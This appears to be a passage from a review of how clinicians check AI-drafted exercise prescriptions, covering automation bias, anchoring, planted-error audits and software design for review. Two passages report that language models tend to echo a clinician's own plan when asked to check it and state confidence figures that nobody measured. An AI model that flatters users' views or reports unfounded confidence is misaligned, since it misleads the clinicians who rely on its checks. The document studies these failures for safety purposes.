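Most reviewers will use both a clinician and a model, so they rarely have to choose between the two. Sortino and colleagues tested a similar arrangement at the University of Catania. An orthopaedic doctor supplied five real prescriptions for a long-term exercise programme. For each prescription, the researchers obtained three one-month plans: one from an exercise specialist with more than ten years' experience, one from a specialist with less than two years' experience who used GPT-5, and one from GPT-5 alone. All three worked from the same standard request.

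A total of 135 doctors, physiotherapists and exercise specialists rated the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. Each rater compared the three plans for one condition.

| Condition (mean score out of 5) | Expert | Novice with GPT-5 | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 4.35 | 3.96 | 3.38 |
| Low back pain | 4.67 | 4.35 | 3.73 |
| Osteoporosis | 4.58 | 4.02 | 3.78 |
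| High risk of falls | 4.54 | 4.36 | 3.88 |
| Lower-limb osteoarthritis | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.48 |

The expert ranked first and GPT-5 alone ranked last in every comparison. The expert's lead over the novice was not statistically significant for scoliosis or falls, nor was the novice's lead over GPT-5 alone for osteoporosis. On safety, the expert's osteoarthritis plans scored 4.64, the novice's 4.04 and those from GPT-5 alone 3.52. The expert and GPT-5 differed least on fall-prevention plans. Sortino and colleagues suggest this may be because such programmes are highly standardised and so easier for an AI to reproduce.

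Sortino and colleagues' study can't show that AI support improved the novice's plans, although they conclude that it did. As they acknowledge, they had no plans from a novice working without AI, so the novice might have done just as well alone. The expert didn't use AI, so the study also doesn't show whether it would help or hinder an experienced physiotherapist. With only one expert and one novice, the gap between them could come more from individual differences than from ten years of practice. GPT-5 got a single attempt, newer models have replaced it, and no patient followed any of the plans.

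In the study, a person with modest experience working with the model produced better-rated plans than the model alone for four of the five conditions. This is a reason to keep a clinician involved, but it is not evidence that the combination produces better plans than a clinician alone.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Sortino and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a language model improved clinicians' diagnoses in complex critical illness. But at the ten Dutch rehabilitation centres that used guideline-based software, the share of programmes matching the recommended ones barely changed. Software seems to help some clinicians with some tasks, but nobody has yet shown that it helps them prescribe exercise.

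### When review does more good than harm

Clinicians catch mistakes when they review plans, but they also make some. They accept some bad plans and make some good ones worse, for instance by cutting an exercise dose that the patient could have managed. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Suppose a clinician reviews 100 plans, of which 10 are unsuitable. If the clinician corrects 70% of the unsuitable plans but also changes 10% of the suitable ones, the review will fix seven plans and needlessly change nine.

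That sounds like a poor bargain, but an error that reaches the patient may do much more damage than a needless change. Review does more good than harm if a missed error costs more than this multiple of a needless change:

(suitable plans × share needlessly changed) ÷ (unsuitable plans × share corrected)

= (90 × 0.10) ÷ (10 × 0.70) = 9 ÷ 7, or about 1.3

An error that makes a knee flare up and stops exercise for two weeks would probably do more harm than a change that keeps the exercise dose lower for a week.

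If only one plan in 100 is unsuitable, the multiple becomes (99 × 0.10) ÷ (1 × 0.70), or about 14. Review may still be worthwhile for someone with heart disease, because a missed error could put them in hospital, but it is harder to justify for healthy people doing gentle exercise. These calculations leave out the clinician's time. If reading a plan is a tenth as burdensome as a needless change, the two multiples rise to about 2.7 and 28.

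The obvious response is to review plans selectively. Suppose a service issues 1,000 plans. Of the 200 for patients with heart disease, recent surgery or similar risks, 10% are unsuitable, compared with 1% of the other 800.

| Which plans a clinician reviews | Unsuitable plans fixed | Suitable plans disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | About 20 | About 97 |
| Only the 200 higher-risk plans | 14 | 18 |

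Reviewing only the higher-risk plans keeps about 70% of the benefit and avoids more than 80% of the needless changes, but it misses eight unsuitable plans among the other 800. It also works only if the service can tell who is at higher risk. Someone who forgets to mention heart failure will end up in the wrong group, so the service has to ask about symptoms and conditions before it sorts the plans.

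All these inputs are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. When clinicians read 80 plans for people with cancer or stroke, they changed or rejected 43. If all 43 were unsuitable, review would be worthwhile even if a missed error were only an eighth as bad as a needless change. If only the two plans they judged clearly unsafe were unsuitable, a missed error would have to be about 5.6 times as bad as a needless change for review to be worthwhile. The true figure is uncertain, partly because some of the clinicians' changes may have been needless.

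Reviewers can improve the odds by leaving harmless differences alone. If the clinician in the first example needlessly changed 5% of suitable plans instead of 10%, the multiple would fall from 1.3 to about 0.6.

### When a reviewer may defer

None of the three positions works as a rule for every case. Their strongest arguments do suggest four conditions under which a clinician could reasonably adopt a recommendation without working it out independently:

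1. **Validation in similar patients.** Someone has tested the tool for this purpose, in people like this one, and the version in use is the one they tested. Without this, the argument from accuracy has nothing to rest on.
2. **Complete inputs.** The tool had the current diagnosis, medicines, test results and symptoms. A good record says little about how a tool performs when a key fact is missing.
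3. **No decisive fact known only to the clinician.** If the patient has just mentioned new leg swelling, the clinician has better evidence than the tool, however accurate it is on average.
4. **Reversible harm.** If the recommendation proves wrong, the patient can recover fully and someone will notice in time to change course.

The heart-rate range of 94 to 125 in the invented patient's plan fails all four. Nobody has validated the chatbot for patients like her, the request left out her exercise test, the reviewer knows that her heart rate peaked at 112, and pushing a failing heart too hard could do lasting damage.

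Her physiotherapist might be able to accept a later recommendation without recalculating the dose. Suppose that in week six she is using an app whose developer has tested it in people with stable heart failure and knee osteoarthritis. The app has her latest scores and correct heart-rate range, and after two sore sessions it suggests holding the dose for a week. She reports nothing unusual, and the worst likely result is a week's lost progress.

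The conditions are a judgement based on the arguments, and nobody has tested them as a rule. A clinician who defers is still responsible for the plan and for checking that the conditions are met. If any condition is not met, the clinician should decide from their own assessment.

### The decision on the invented patient's plan

The reviewer changes the plan instead of rejecting it, because most of its faults come from a few missing facts and the starting dose of 20 minutes is sound. The reviewer asks the cardiologist only whether the beta-blocker explains the small rise in the patient's heart rate during the exercise test. The cardiologist confirms that it does, that her dose of the drug is unchanged and that her heart failure is stable enough for her to start.

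The record should let another clinician see what the AI proposed, what the reviewer issued and why the two differ. It should also give reasons for the parts the reviewer accepted. The Australian Physiotherapy Association wants the patient's consent to the use of AI to be recorded but prescribes no format. The record below takes a few minutes to write, and the reviewer keeps the original AI plan with it.

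| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Source | A general chatbot drafted the plan. The request left out her beta-blocker, exercise test and goals. |
| Kept | 20-minute sessions in week one. She cycled for 20 minutes in clinic at a heart rate of 86; knee pain rose to 4 and was back to 2 the next morning. |
| Heart rate | Changed from 94–125 to 80–90. Her measured peak is 112 on her usual beta-blocker dose. |
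| Progression | Replaced the fixed rise to 200 minutes by week four with a rule based on effort, knee pain and warning signs. The five-minute steps are my judgement. |
| Exercises | Two rides and one walking day. Leg strength and floor practice on two days from week two. Removed crunches. She wants to walk to the shops and get up from the floor. |
| Specialist advice | Cardiologist confirmed stable heart failure, unchanged dose and beta-blocker effect on test. |
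| Patient | Agreed to the use of AI before the draft, and to the changes after we discussed them. Knows which symptoms mean she must stop and get help. |
| Next review | Scores every week. Repeat walking and chair-rise tests at six weeks. |

If her knee flares up in week three, a colleague covering the clinic can see that the 20-minute sessions were based on a trial on the bike and the five-minute increases on judgement. The colleague can then go back to 20 minutes and try smaller increases without repeating the assessment.

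## Why clinicians miss errors in AI advice

A reviewer can know everything needed to spot an error in an AI-generated plan and still miss it. The physiotherapist used the invented patient's exercise test result to lower her heart-rate range. A colleague with the same result, reading the plan at the end of a long clinic, might have approved 125 beats a minute because the rest of the plan looked sensible.

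Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available information shows that the advice is wrong. The best experiments on it involve doctors making diagnoses. None of the experiments below tested physiotherapists or exercise professionals reviewing exercise plans. The closest study had clinicians read 80 AI plans for people with cancer or stroke, but nobody had counted the errors in those plans beforehand, so the study couldn't measure how many the clinicians missed.

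### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Clinicians were misled by faulty software before chatbots existed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which faulty decision support software made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians written cases of hospital patients with breathing failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 73%.

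*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar test with a language model, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

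Doctors who were offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases where it appeared, it lowered them there by an average of about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

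The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap could be because correct advice helped the other doctors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it.

Newer models don't solve the problem if clinicians still can't tell when the advice is wrong. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI received ChatGPT-5.1 advice with planted errors. Those who also saw accuracy warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

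*Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the Pakistani trial, suggests some reasons doctors accept bad advice: they may feel less responsible when a tool contributes to the decision, trust technology too much, or rely on the tool instead of reasoning for themselves. Comparing right with wrong advice can't show which of these happened.

### Anchoring on the first plan

People give too much weight to the first figure they see, an effect known as anchoring. Researchers can measure how far advice shifts someone's estimate:

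weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (advice − own estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of general practitioners estimating cancer risk, in which the average weight was about 0.54. Suppose a physiotherapist would have capped the invented patient's heart rate at 90 and then sees the AI's 125. With a weight of 0.54, the new cap is 90 + 0.54 × 35, or about 109. This is only three beats below the highest rate she reached in a maximal test, even though it looks like a reasonable compromise.

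Moving towards advice is often sensible, since the average of two independent, equally good estimates is usually better than either one. But the AI's 125 shouldn't get equal weight, because the chatbot never had her test result.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate displayed. The AI made them more accurate overall, but its estimates influenced their final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. Wrong AI advice also overturned initially correct assessments at a rate of about 7%.

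A model can also anchor on the clinician's opinion. In an analysis of 58 cases from another trial, cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. If a physiotherapist pastes in their own plan and asks a chatbot to check it, the chatbot may just repeat their opinion.

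### Text that looks complete

A hurried student's draft often shows where the student was unsure, but a chatbot can write just as smoothly when it hasn't seen the patient's exercise test as when it has. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* warns that readers often can't distinguish such text from an expert's.

The format of the advice can add to this impression. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases, most of them with help from GPT-4. Some saw a single diagnosis and others a ranked list of five. When the single diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer 25–31% of the time, compared with 63–80% when the top diagnosis on the list was wrong.

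Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, only five with the single diagnosis and seven with the list, so the comparison is rough. Some radiologists may also have reached the wrong answer on their own. Still, an exercise plan with a heading for every part of FITT-VP and a box marked "Safety" could plausibly seem complete too, so that a reviewer stops looking for what is missing.

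References can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions, view an AI answer with its sources, and decide whether to change their own. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to.

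Those numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so any who were already half persuaded may have been generous. The same could happen with an exercise plan that cites the ACSM. The guideline is real and does recommend moderate exercise, but that doesn't make 125 right for the invented patient.

### Missing stop rules and other omissions

A missing stop rule, like any omission, should be harder to notice than a dangerous exercise. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, makes the same point. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) calls omissions a possible "silent killer", but reports no known large study of their effects.

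The available evidence doesn't clearly support the idea. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how well people find omissions in medical text. In a study with planted errors, doctors caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of factual errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half the omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports found 62% on average, ranging individually from 42% to 92%.

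In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors gave feedback on AI summaries of patient records in ordinary use. They reported missing information more often than invented information, but their feedback can't show how much they overlooked.

Exercise plans may be harder to check than consultation notes. A doctor can compare a note with a recording of the consultation, but no document lists everything that belongs in a particular patient's plan. The reviewer has to know, for example, that a patient with heart failure needs to be told to stop exercising and get help if her legs swell.

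A second AI often fails to catch omissions. Fox and colleagues asked AI reviewers to score clinical notes containing an error and otherwise identical notes without it. The reviewers gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time when facts had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. The reviewers did better when they first listed the facts that should be present and then looked for each one, but even the best method found only 37% of the notes with omissions. Someone who wants a chatbot to check for a stop rule should therefore ask about the stop rule by name.

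### Time pressure and rare errors

Rosbach and colleagues put the pathology experts under time pressure for half of the images. Under pressure, the experts relied more on the AI. They didn't accept wrong advice more often, but when they accepted it, their answers were further from the truth. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists under time pressure also relied more on AI advice, and it mattered less whether the advice matched their own view. A reviewer in a hurry might therefore approve no more bad plans than usual, but the doses in those plans might be further from safe.

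Attention also fades when errors are rare. If 8% of plans contain a serious error, a reviewer has a 43% chance of reading ten sound plans in a row. If 1% do, the chance of reading 50 sound plans in a row is about 60%. After a run like that, a reviewer may naturally expect the next plan to be sound.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even among the most experienced radiologists, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was right to 45.5% when it was wrong.

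Errors were common in these trials. One had 12 errors in 40, and in Qazi and colleagues' trial half the recommendations were wrong. Errors this frequent may have made some participants suspicious. Clinicians could be less vigilant in a clinic where serious errors turn up once a week, but these trials can't show how much less.

### Novices and experts

Less experienced clinicians are usually more likely to miss errors in AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey written descriptions of 15 invented breast scans. Each description came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk that was either right or deliberately wrong. The table compares the residents' choices of what to do next with the mammogram ratings in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

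| Group | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Wrong advice hardly affected the advanced residents, but in the other experiment it misled radiologists with far more experience. One likely reason is that the errors shown to the residents were easier to see. The false risk estimates were 33 to 80 points away from the right ones, and the advanced residents typically rated their confidence in them at 1 out of 5. The residents also had not seen a run of correct answers beforehand.

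Experience helps clinicians catch errors most when it is in the area the advice covers. In wound care, Kücking and colleagues (2024) found that people with certified wound-care training agreed less often with wrong AI recommendations. A physiotherapist with 20 years in sports injuries may be close to a novice when checking an exercise plan for a patient with heart failure.

Confidence is a less reliable guide. The pathology experts who were confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A reviewer may feel sure of a plan after reading it simply because it is confidently worded.

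### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI for long enough might lose the ability to catch its errors. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues). Experienced doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

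The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the decline. The patients examined without AI and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would last or whether regular practice without the tool would reverse it.

Later experiments with language models mostly measure what clinicians do in a single sitting, which can't reveal a decline. Spitzer and colleagues, for example, tested each radiologist once and called for studies that follow doctors over time. A physiotherapist who no longer works out heart-rate ranges may become slower to see what is wrong with 125, but the colonoscopy study supports this only indirectly. New graduates may face a different problem, since they could start reviewing AI plans before they learn to write their own.

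### Rejecting sound advice

Clinicians also reject advice they should take. In 171 of the decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. The doctors kept their wrong answer in 61 of these (36%). Here too, they adopted the AI's answer more often when a source appeared to support it (77%) than when none did (34%).

Overall, the AI led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones. Ignoring the AI would have prevented both kinds of change, so telling reviewers to distrust everything an AI produces could do more harm than good, at least when the AI is usually right.

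Access to a good model may make little difference if clinicians don't use its advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though the model alone scored higher than the doctors. In a more recent trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as evidence against automation bias, but the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

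When clinicians reject sound exercise advice, they often keep the dose of exercise too low. For example, a physiotherapist who thinks of people with heart failure as fragile might reject an app's suggestion that one such patient pedal harder, even though the patient's recent effort scores are low and her knee problem is no worse.

### What a day's review catches

Suppose a service produces 100 plans a day, of which 8 contain a serious error. Reviewers spend three minutes on each plan, or five hours a day in total, and catch 70% of the errors. On average, they stop 5.6 errors a day and 2.4 reach patients.

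A manager then halves the time to 90 seconds, and detection falls to 50%.

| Review | Hours a day | Errors caught | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 90 seconds a plan, 50% caught | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Three minutes a plan, 70% caught | 5 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Three minutes a plan, 30% caught | 5 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

Cutting each check from three minutes to 90 seconds saves two and a half hours a day but lets through another 1.6 serious errors, or 400 over 250 working days. Clinicians stop one error for every 38 minutes spent on the first 90 seconds of checks, and one for every 94 minutes spent on the second 90 seconds. The extra time is still well spent if the error could put someone in hospital.

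With only two and a half hours, reviewers could instead spend three minutes on each of the 50 riskiest plans. That catches more errors than rushing through all 100 only if those 50 contain at least six of the eight errors.

These figures are illustrative, and a 70% catch rate may be optimistic. The last row uses 30%, which is close to the share of errors doctors caught in the planted-error study of clinical notes. At that rate, a service could pay for five hours of review a day and still send out most of its serious errors. Three minutes also leaves little time for corrections. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

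### Signs that review has become nominal

The College of Physiotherapists of Ontario warns physiotherapists about relying too much on AI, but its guidance does not include a way to measure whether their checks work. A clinic's software logs can provide some clues.

Near-total acceptance is one sign that a reviewer is missing errors. If 8 plans in 100 contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 70% of them, the reviewer should be changing or rejecting at least five or six plans in every 100. Someone who accepts 99% unchanged is probably missing most of the errors, unless the plans are much better than the service assumes. By contrast, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in trials of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them.

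At 240 words a minute, a 400-word plan takes 100 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves it after ten seconds hasn't read it in full. A long viewing time is weaker evidence that the reviewer read the plan, because it may have been open during a phone call. Checking whether the reviewer opened the patient's record also helps.

### Planted-error tests

A service can measure detection most directly by showing reviewers known errors and counting how many they catch. It could take plans that several clinicians agree are sound and alter some of them by raising a heart-rate limit, adding hard intervals for a patient with severe retinopathy, or deleting a stop rule. It would then mix the test plans into the normal queue, using invented patients, and block the plans from release. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when.

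Waiting for errors to occur naturally takes much longer. Amoei and colleagues point out that if about 1% of cases involve serious harm, a service needs to examine around 1,000 cases to expect to find ten such cases.

Small tests measure error detection imprecisely. A reviewer who catches 7 of 10 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. Catching 28 of 40 gives the same rate with a narrower interval, from 55% to 82%. A clinic may need to pool results from several reviewers to tell whether shorter appointments have reduced detection.

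The test also needs unaltered plans, to show how often reviewers raise false alarms. Suppose one physiotherapist catches 28 of 40 planted errors and changes 6 of 60 sound plans, and another catches 30 errors but changes 40 of the sound plans. The second has the higher detection rate but needlessly changes two-thirds of the sound plans. Fox and colleagues consider a detection rate impossible to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

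Detection rates for omissions should be reported separately, because a high average can hide a type of error that is always missed. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested an automatic grader on records of AI systems carrying out clinical tasks, in which researchers had planted errors. The grader caught 91% of the errors overall but passed all 38 records in which the system had skipped a laboratory check.

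A reviewer may perform differently on real errors than on planted ones. One of Fox and colleagues' AI checkers raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean notes in their constructed test, but on 22.4% of real notes in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong. Human reviewers' performance might differ less between tests and real work, but a clinic can check this by having a second clinician review a random sample of the real plans that its reviewers accepted.

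## Software that makes advice easy to check, change or reject

The colleague who approved a limit of 125 beats a minute at the end of a long clinic could have opened the invented patient's exercise test with a click or two. If the software had shown her measured peak of 112 beside the proposed limit, the error would have been easy to notice. Developers can't ensure that reviewers are careful, but they can put the important facts next to the advice and make changing a plan as easy as approving it.

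### A reviewable screen, part by part

The June 2026 review in *Healthcare*, *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, proposes four explanation elements for exercise software:

- **Evidence source:** a card that opens with a tap and gives the source, its date and the grade of evidence.
- **Risk warnings:** contraindications and stop rules, which the user acknowledges before harder exercise.
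- **Reasoning path:** a short panel listing the patient data, guidance and rules that shaped the dose.
- **Reasonable alternatives:** for example, a gentler option, with a note on why the software did or did not favour it.

Pan and colleagues state that the elements are untested, so they are a sensible starting point for a design but are not proven to work. The table adds some parts and fills them in for the AI plan that the reviewer had to correct for the invented patient.

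| Part of the screen | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Patient facts used | Age 64, stable heart failure, knee osteoarthritis |
| Facts missing | Medicines, exercise test, goals |
| Source of each recommendation | Guideline and date for the weekly total; none found for the four-week build-up |
| Contraindications considered | Recent worsening of heart failure: record says no. Chest pain at rest: not recorded |
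| Uncertainty | Heart-rate range estimated from age, so unreliable if she takes a beta-blocker |
| Alternatives | Pace by effort (12 to 13 out of 20) until a test result is available |
| Editing | A separate field for each part of FITT-VP |
| Decision | "Accept", "Change" and "Reject", in the same size and one click each |
| Log | Proposed 94–125, issued 80–90, with the reviewer's name, the date, the reason and the model version |

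For this patient, the second row would probably have helped most, because a reviewer who sees "exercise test: missing" knows what to look for. The contraindications row has to separate "no" from "not recorded", because an empty field does not mean that the patient has no chest pain.

Uncertainty is harder to display. If a language model writes that it is 90% confident, it generated that figure like the rest of its text, and nobody measured it. A note explaining which number is an estimate and what it depends on is more useful. Accuracy warnings helped the doctors in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, so such a note may help too.

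Separate FITT-VP fields let the reviewer change one part of the advice and keep the rest, but the software should then update any fields that depend on the change. If the reviewer cuts five 40-minute rides a week to three, the weekly volume should automatically fall from 200 minutes to 120.

Many systems ask clinicians to type a reason for rejecting advice but not for accepting it, so a tired clinician may accept advice just to avoid typing. Asking for a few words in both cases, or in neither, removes this imbalance. Pan and colleagues suggest logging the outputs, sources, software versions, overrides, symptom reports and escalations so that a service can later work out how a bad plan reached a patient.

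All of this could easily fill three screens, which most users wouldn't read. The software should show the missing facts and the safety limits at the top, and users can tap to open the full guideline.

### What explanations do to trust

Experiments give only partial support to the idea that explanations help clinicians catch an AI model's errors. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with image-based explanations showing what the model had relied on. The difference was not statistically significant. The explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but most clinicians did not recognize this as a warning.

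Explanations can also lead people to trust advice more than they should. The dermatology doctors were more easily misled when a source seemed to support the AI's answer, and the radiologists were more easily misled when the advice came as a ranked list. Two of the four proposed elements, the evidence card and the list of alternatives, therefore each resemble something that made doctors easier to mislead in an experiment. Both could still be useful, but developers should test them with wrong plans as well as right ones.

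Min Hun Lee and colleagues have run the most relevant experiments, with therapists who judge how well stroke survivors move. In *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment* (2021), their system showed therapists which features of a patient's movement mattered most for the assessment. Therapists agreed with one another more when they had this analysis (an average F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect) than when they used a system without it (0.66). They could also correct the system, and its F1 score rose from 0.84 to 0.91 after the researchers tuned it with that feedback.

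*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023) tested wrong advice, because agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. Min Hun Lee and Chew asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to assess stroke survivors' movements with AI help. Some of the AI's explanations only highlighted important features, while others also included a counterfactual, which describes how the patient's movement would have to differ for the AI to give a different answer.

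| Fall in F1 score (points out of 100) when the AI was wrong | Highlighted features | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Laypeople | 18.0 | 14.0 |

Both groups still relied too much on wrong answers, but counterfactuals reduced this over-reliance by 21% compared with highlighted features alone. A likely reason is that a counterfactual gives the therapist something to check. The size of the effect is very uncertain because only seven therapists took part, and they judged movements rather than exercise plans.

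For the invented patient, a counterfactual might read, "If her peak heart rate is 112 and not 156, the range becomes 80 to 96." A physiotherapist reading that will probably look up the peak. The software should produce the sentence by changing the peak and recalculating the range. If a language model writes a plausible "what if" instead, the reviewer is checking one piece of generated text against another.

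### How clinicians negotiate with advice

Clinicians can follow part of a recommendation without accepting all of it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud as they used an AI tool that recommended treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Some ignored the tool and some trusted it, but they often followed one part of a recommendation, rejected another and put off a third until they knew more. The researchers call this negotiation.

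Explanations generally made these clinicians more confident in the AI, but they varied widely in whether they followed a particular recommendation. Sepsis treatment resembles exercise prescription in that experienced clinicians differ over what to do, and a patient can do badly after a reasonable decision. The study can't show whether negotiating led to better treatment, because nobody treated a patient based on it.

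The best argument for letting reviewers edit each FITT-VP part separately is that they may negotiate with the advice, keeping some parts and changing others. The reviewer for the invented patient kept the 20-minute sessions and replaced most of the rest. A screen that offered only "approve" and "regenerate" would have pushed the reviewer to accept or reject the whole plan, and regenerating it might have changed the session length, the one part that was right.

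### Asking for the clinician's view first

A different approach is to make reviewers think before they see the advice or can act on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrate in a meal, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In one version people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, in another they had to wait for it, and in a third they had to ask for it.

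These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The participants were not clinicians and nobody's health was at stake. Still, a clinic manager who chooses software by how much staff like the demonstration could reject the designs that best prevent over-reliance.

Doctors' results are less clear-cut. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues randomised 70 clinicians working on diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who gave their own first 82%, and those with conventional resources 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant. Both groups also received an AI-written summary of where the AI and the clinician agreed and differed. The AI alone scored 90%, so relying on it carried little risk. The order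 may matter more when the advice is poor, but this trial was not designed to test that.

Software can critique the clinician's plan instead of offering its own. Guerlain and colleagues (1999), in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, studied laboratory technologists identifying antibodies in blood. Those who worked with a checklist and a program that flagged their mistakes made fewer errors than those who used the same program with these features switched off. An exercise version would let the physiotherapist write the plan first, then point out problems such as a missing stop rule.

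However, a language model that critiques a clinician's plan may just agree with it, since models can also anchor on the clinician's opinion. The software can avoid this by storing the clinician's view, generating the model's plan without showing the model that view, and then comparing the two.

Asking reviewers for their own view first takes time. Suppose the service with 100 plans a day, 8 serious errors and a 70% catch rate has reviewers type a starting dose and the main limits for each plan. At 30 seconds a plan, this adds 50 minutes a day. If the catch rate rises to 75%, the service stops 0.4 more errors a day, or one for every 125 minutes of added work. If only the 20 riskiest plans need this step, and they contain half the errors, the same rise in the catch rate stops one more error for every 50 minutes. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest reserving forced steps for patients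 who could come to serious harm. Reviewers who face the same pause on every plan will also learn to click through it.

### When the therapist writes and the model translates

When the therapist writes the exercise plan, there is no AI plan to anchor reviewers. *Clinician-Directed Large Language Model Software Generation for Therapeutic Interventions in Physical Rehabilitation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system in which the therapist writes the exercises and a language model turns them into software that guides the patient. The model was instructed to deliver the therapist's wording exactly, apart from small clarifications such as what "this" refers to.

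Twenty licensed US physical and occupational therapists each held a remote session with an actor who simulated a weak right arm and wore a brace that limited the elbow. Each therapist then designed two exercises, one by editing a worksheet and one from scratch. Grok 3 beta, which had outperformed three other models in a small test, converted these exercises into 40 programmes containing 398 instructions in total. The patient wore a headset that read the instructions aloud and used cameras and motion sensors to check whether the patient had carried them out.

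| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Instructions delivered as written | 397 of 398 |
| Completion judged correctly | 352 of 398 (88.4%) |
| Instructions with an invented condition in the monitoring code | 10 of 398 |
| Instructions paced acceptably | 369 of 398 |
| Therapists who found it easy to create software | 20 of 20 |
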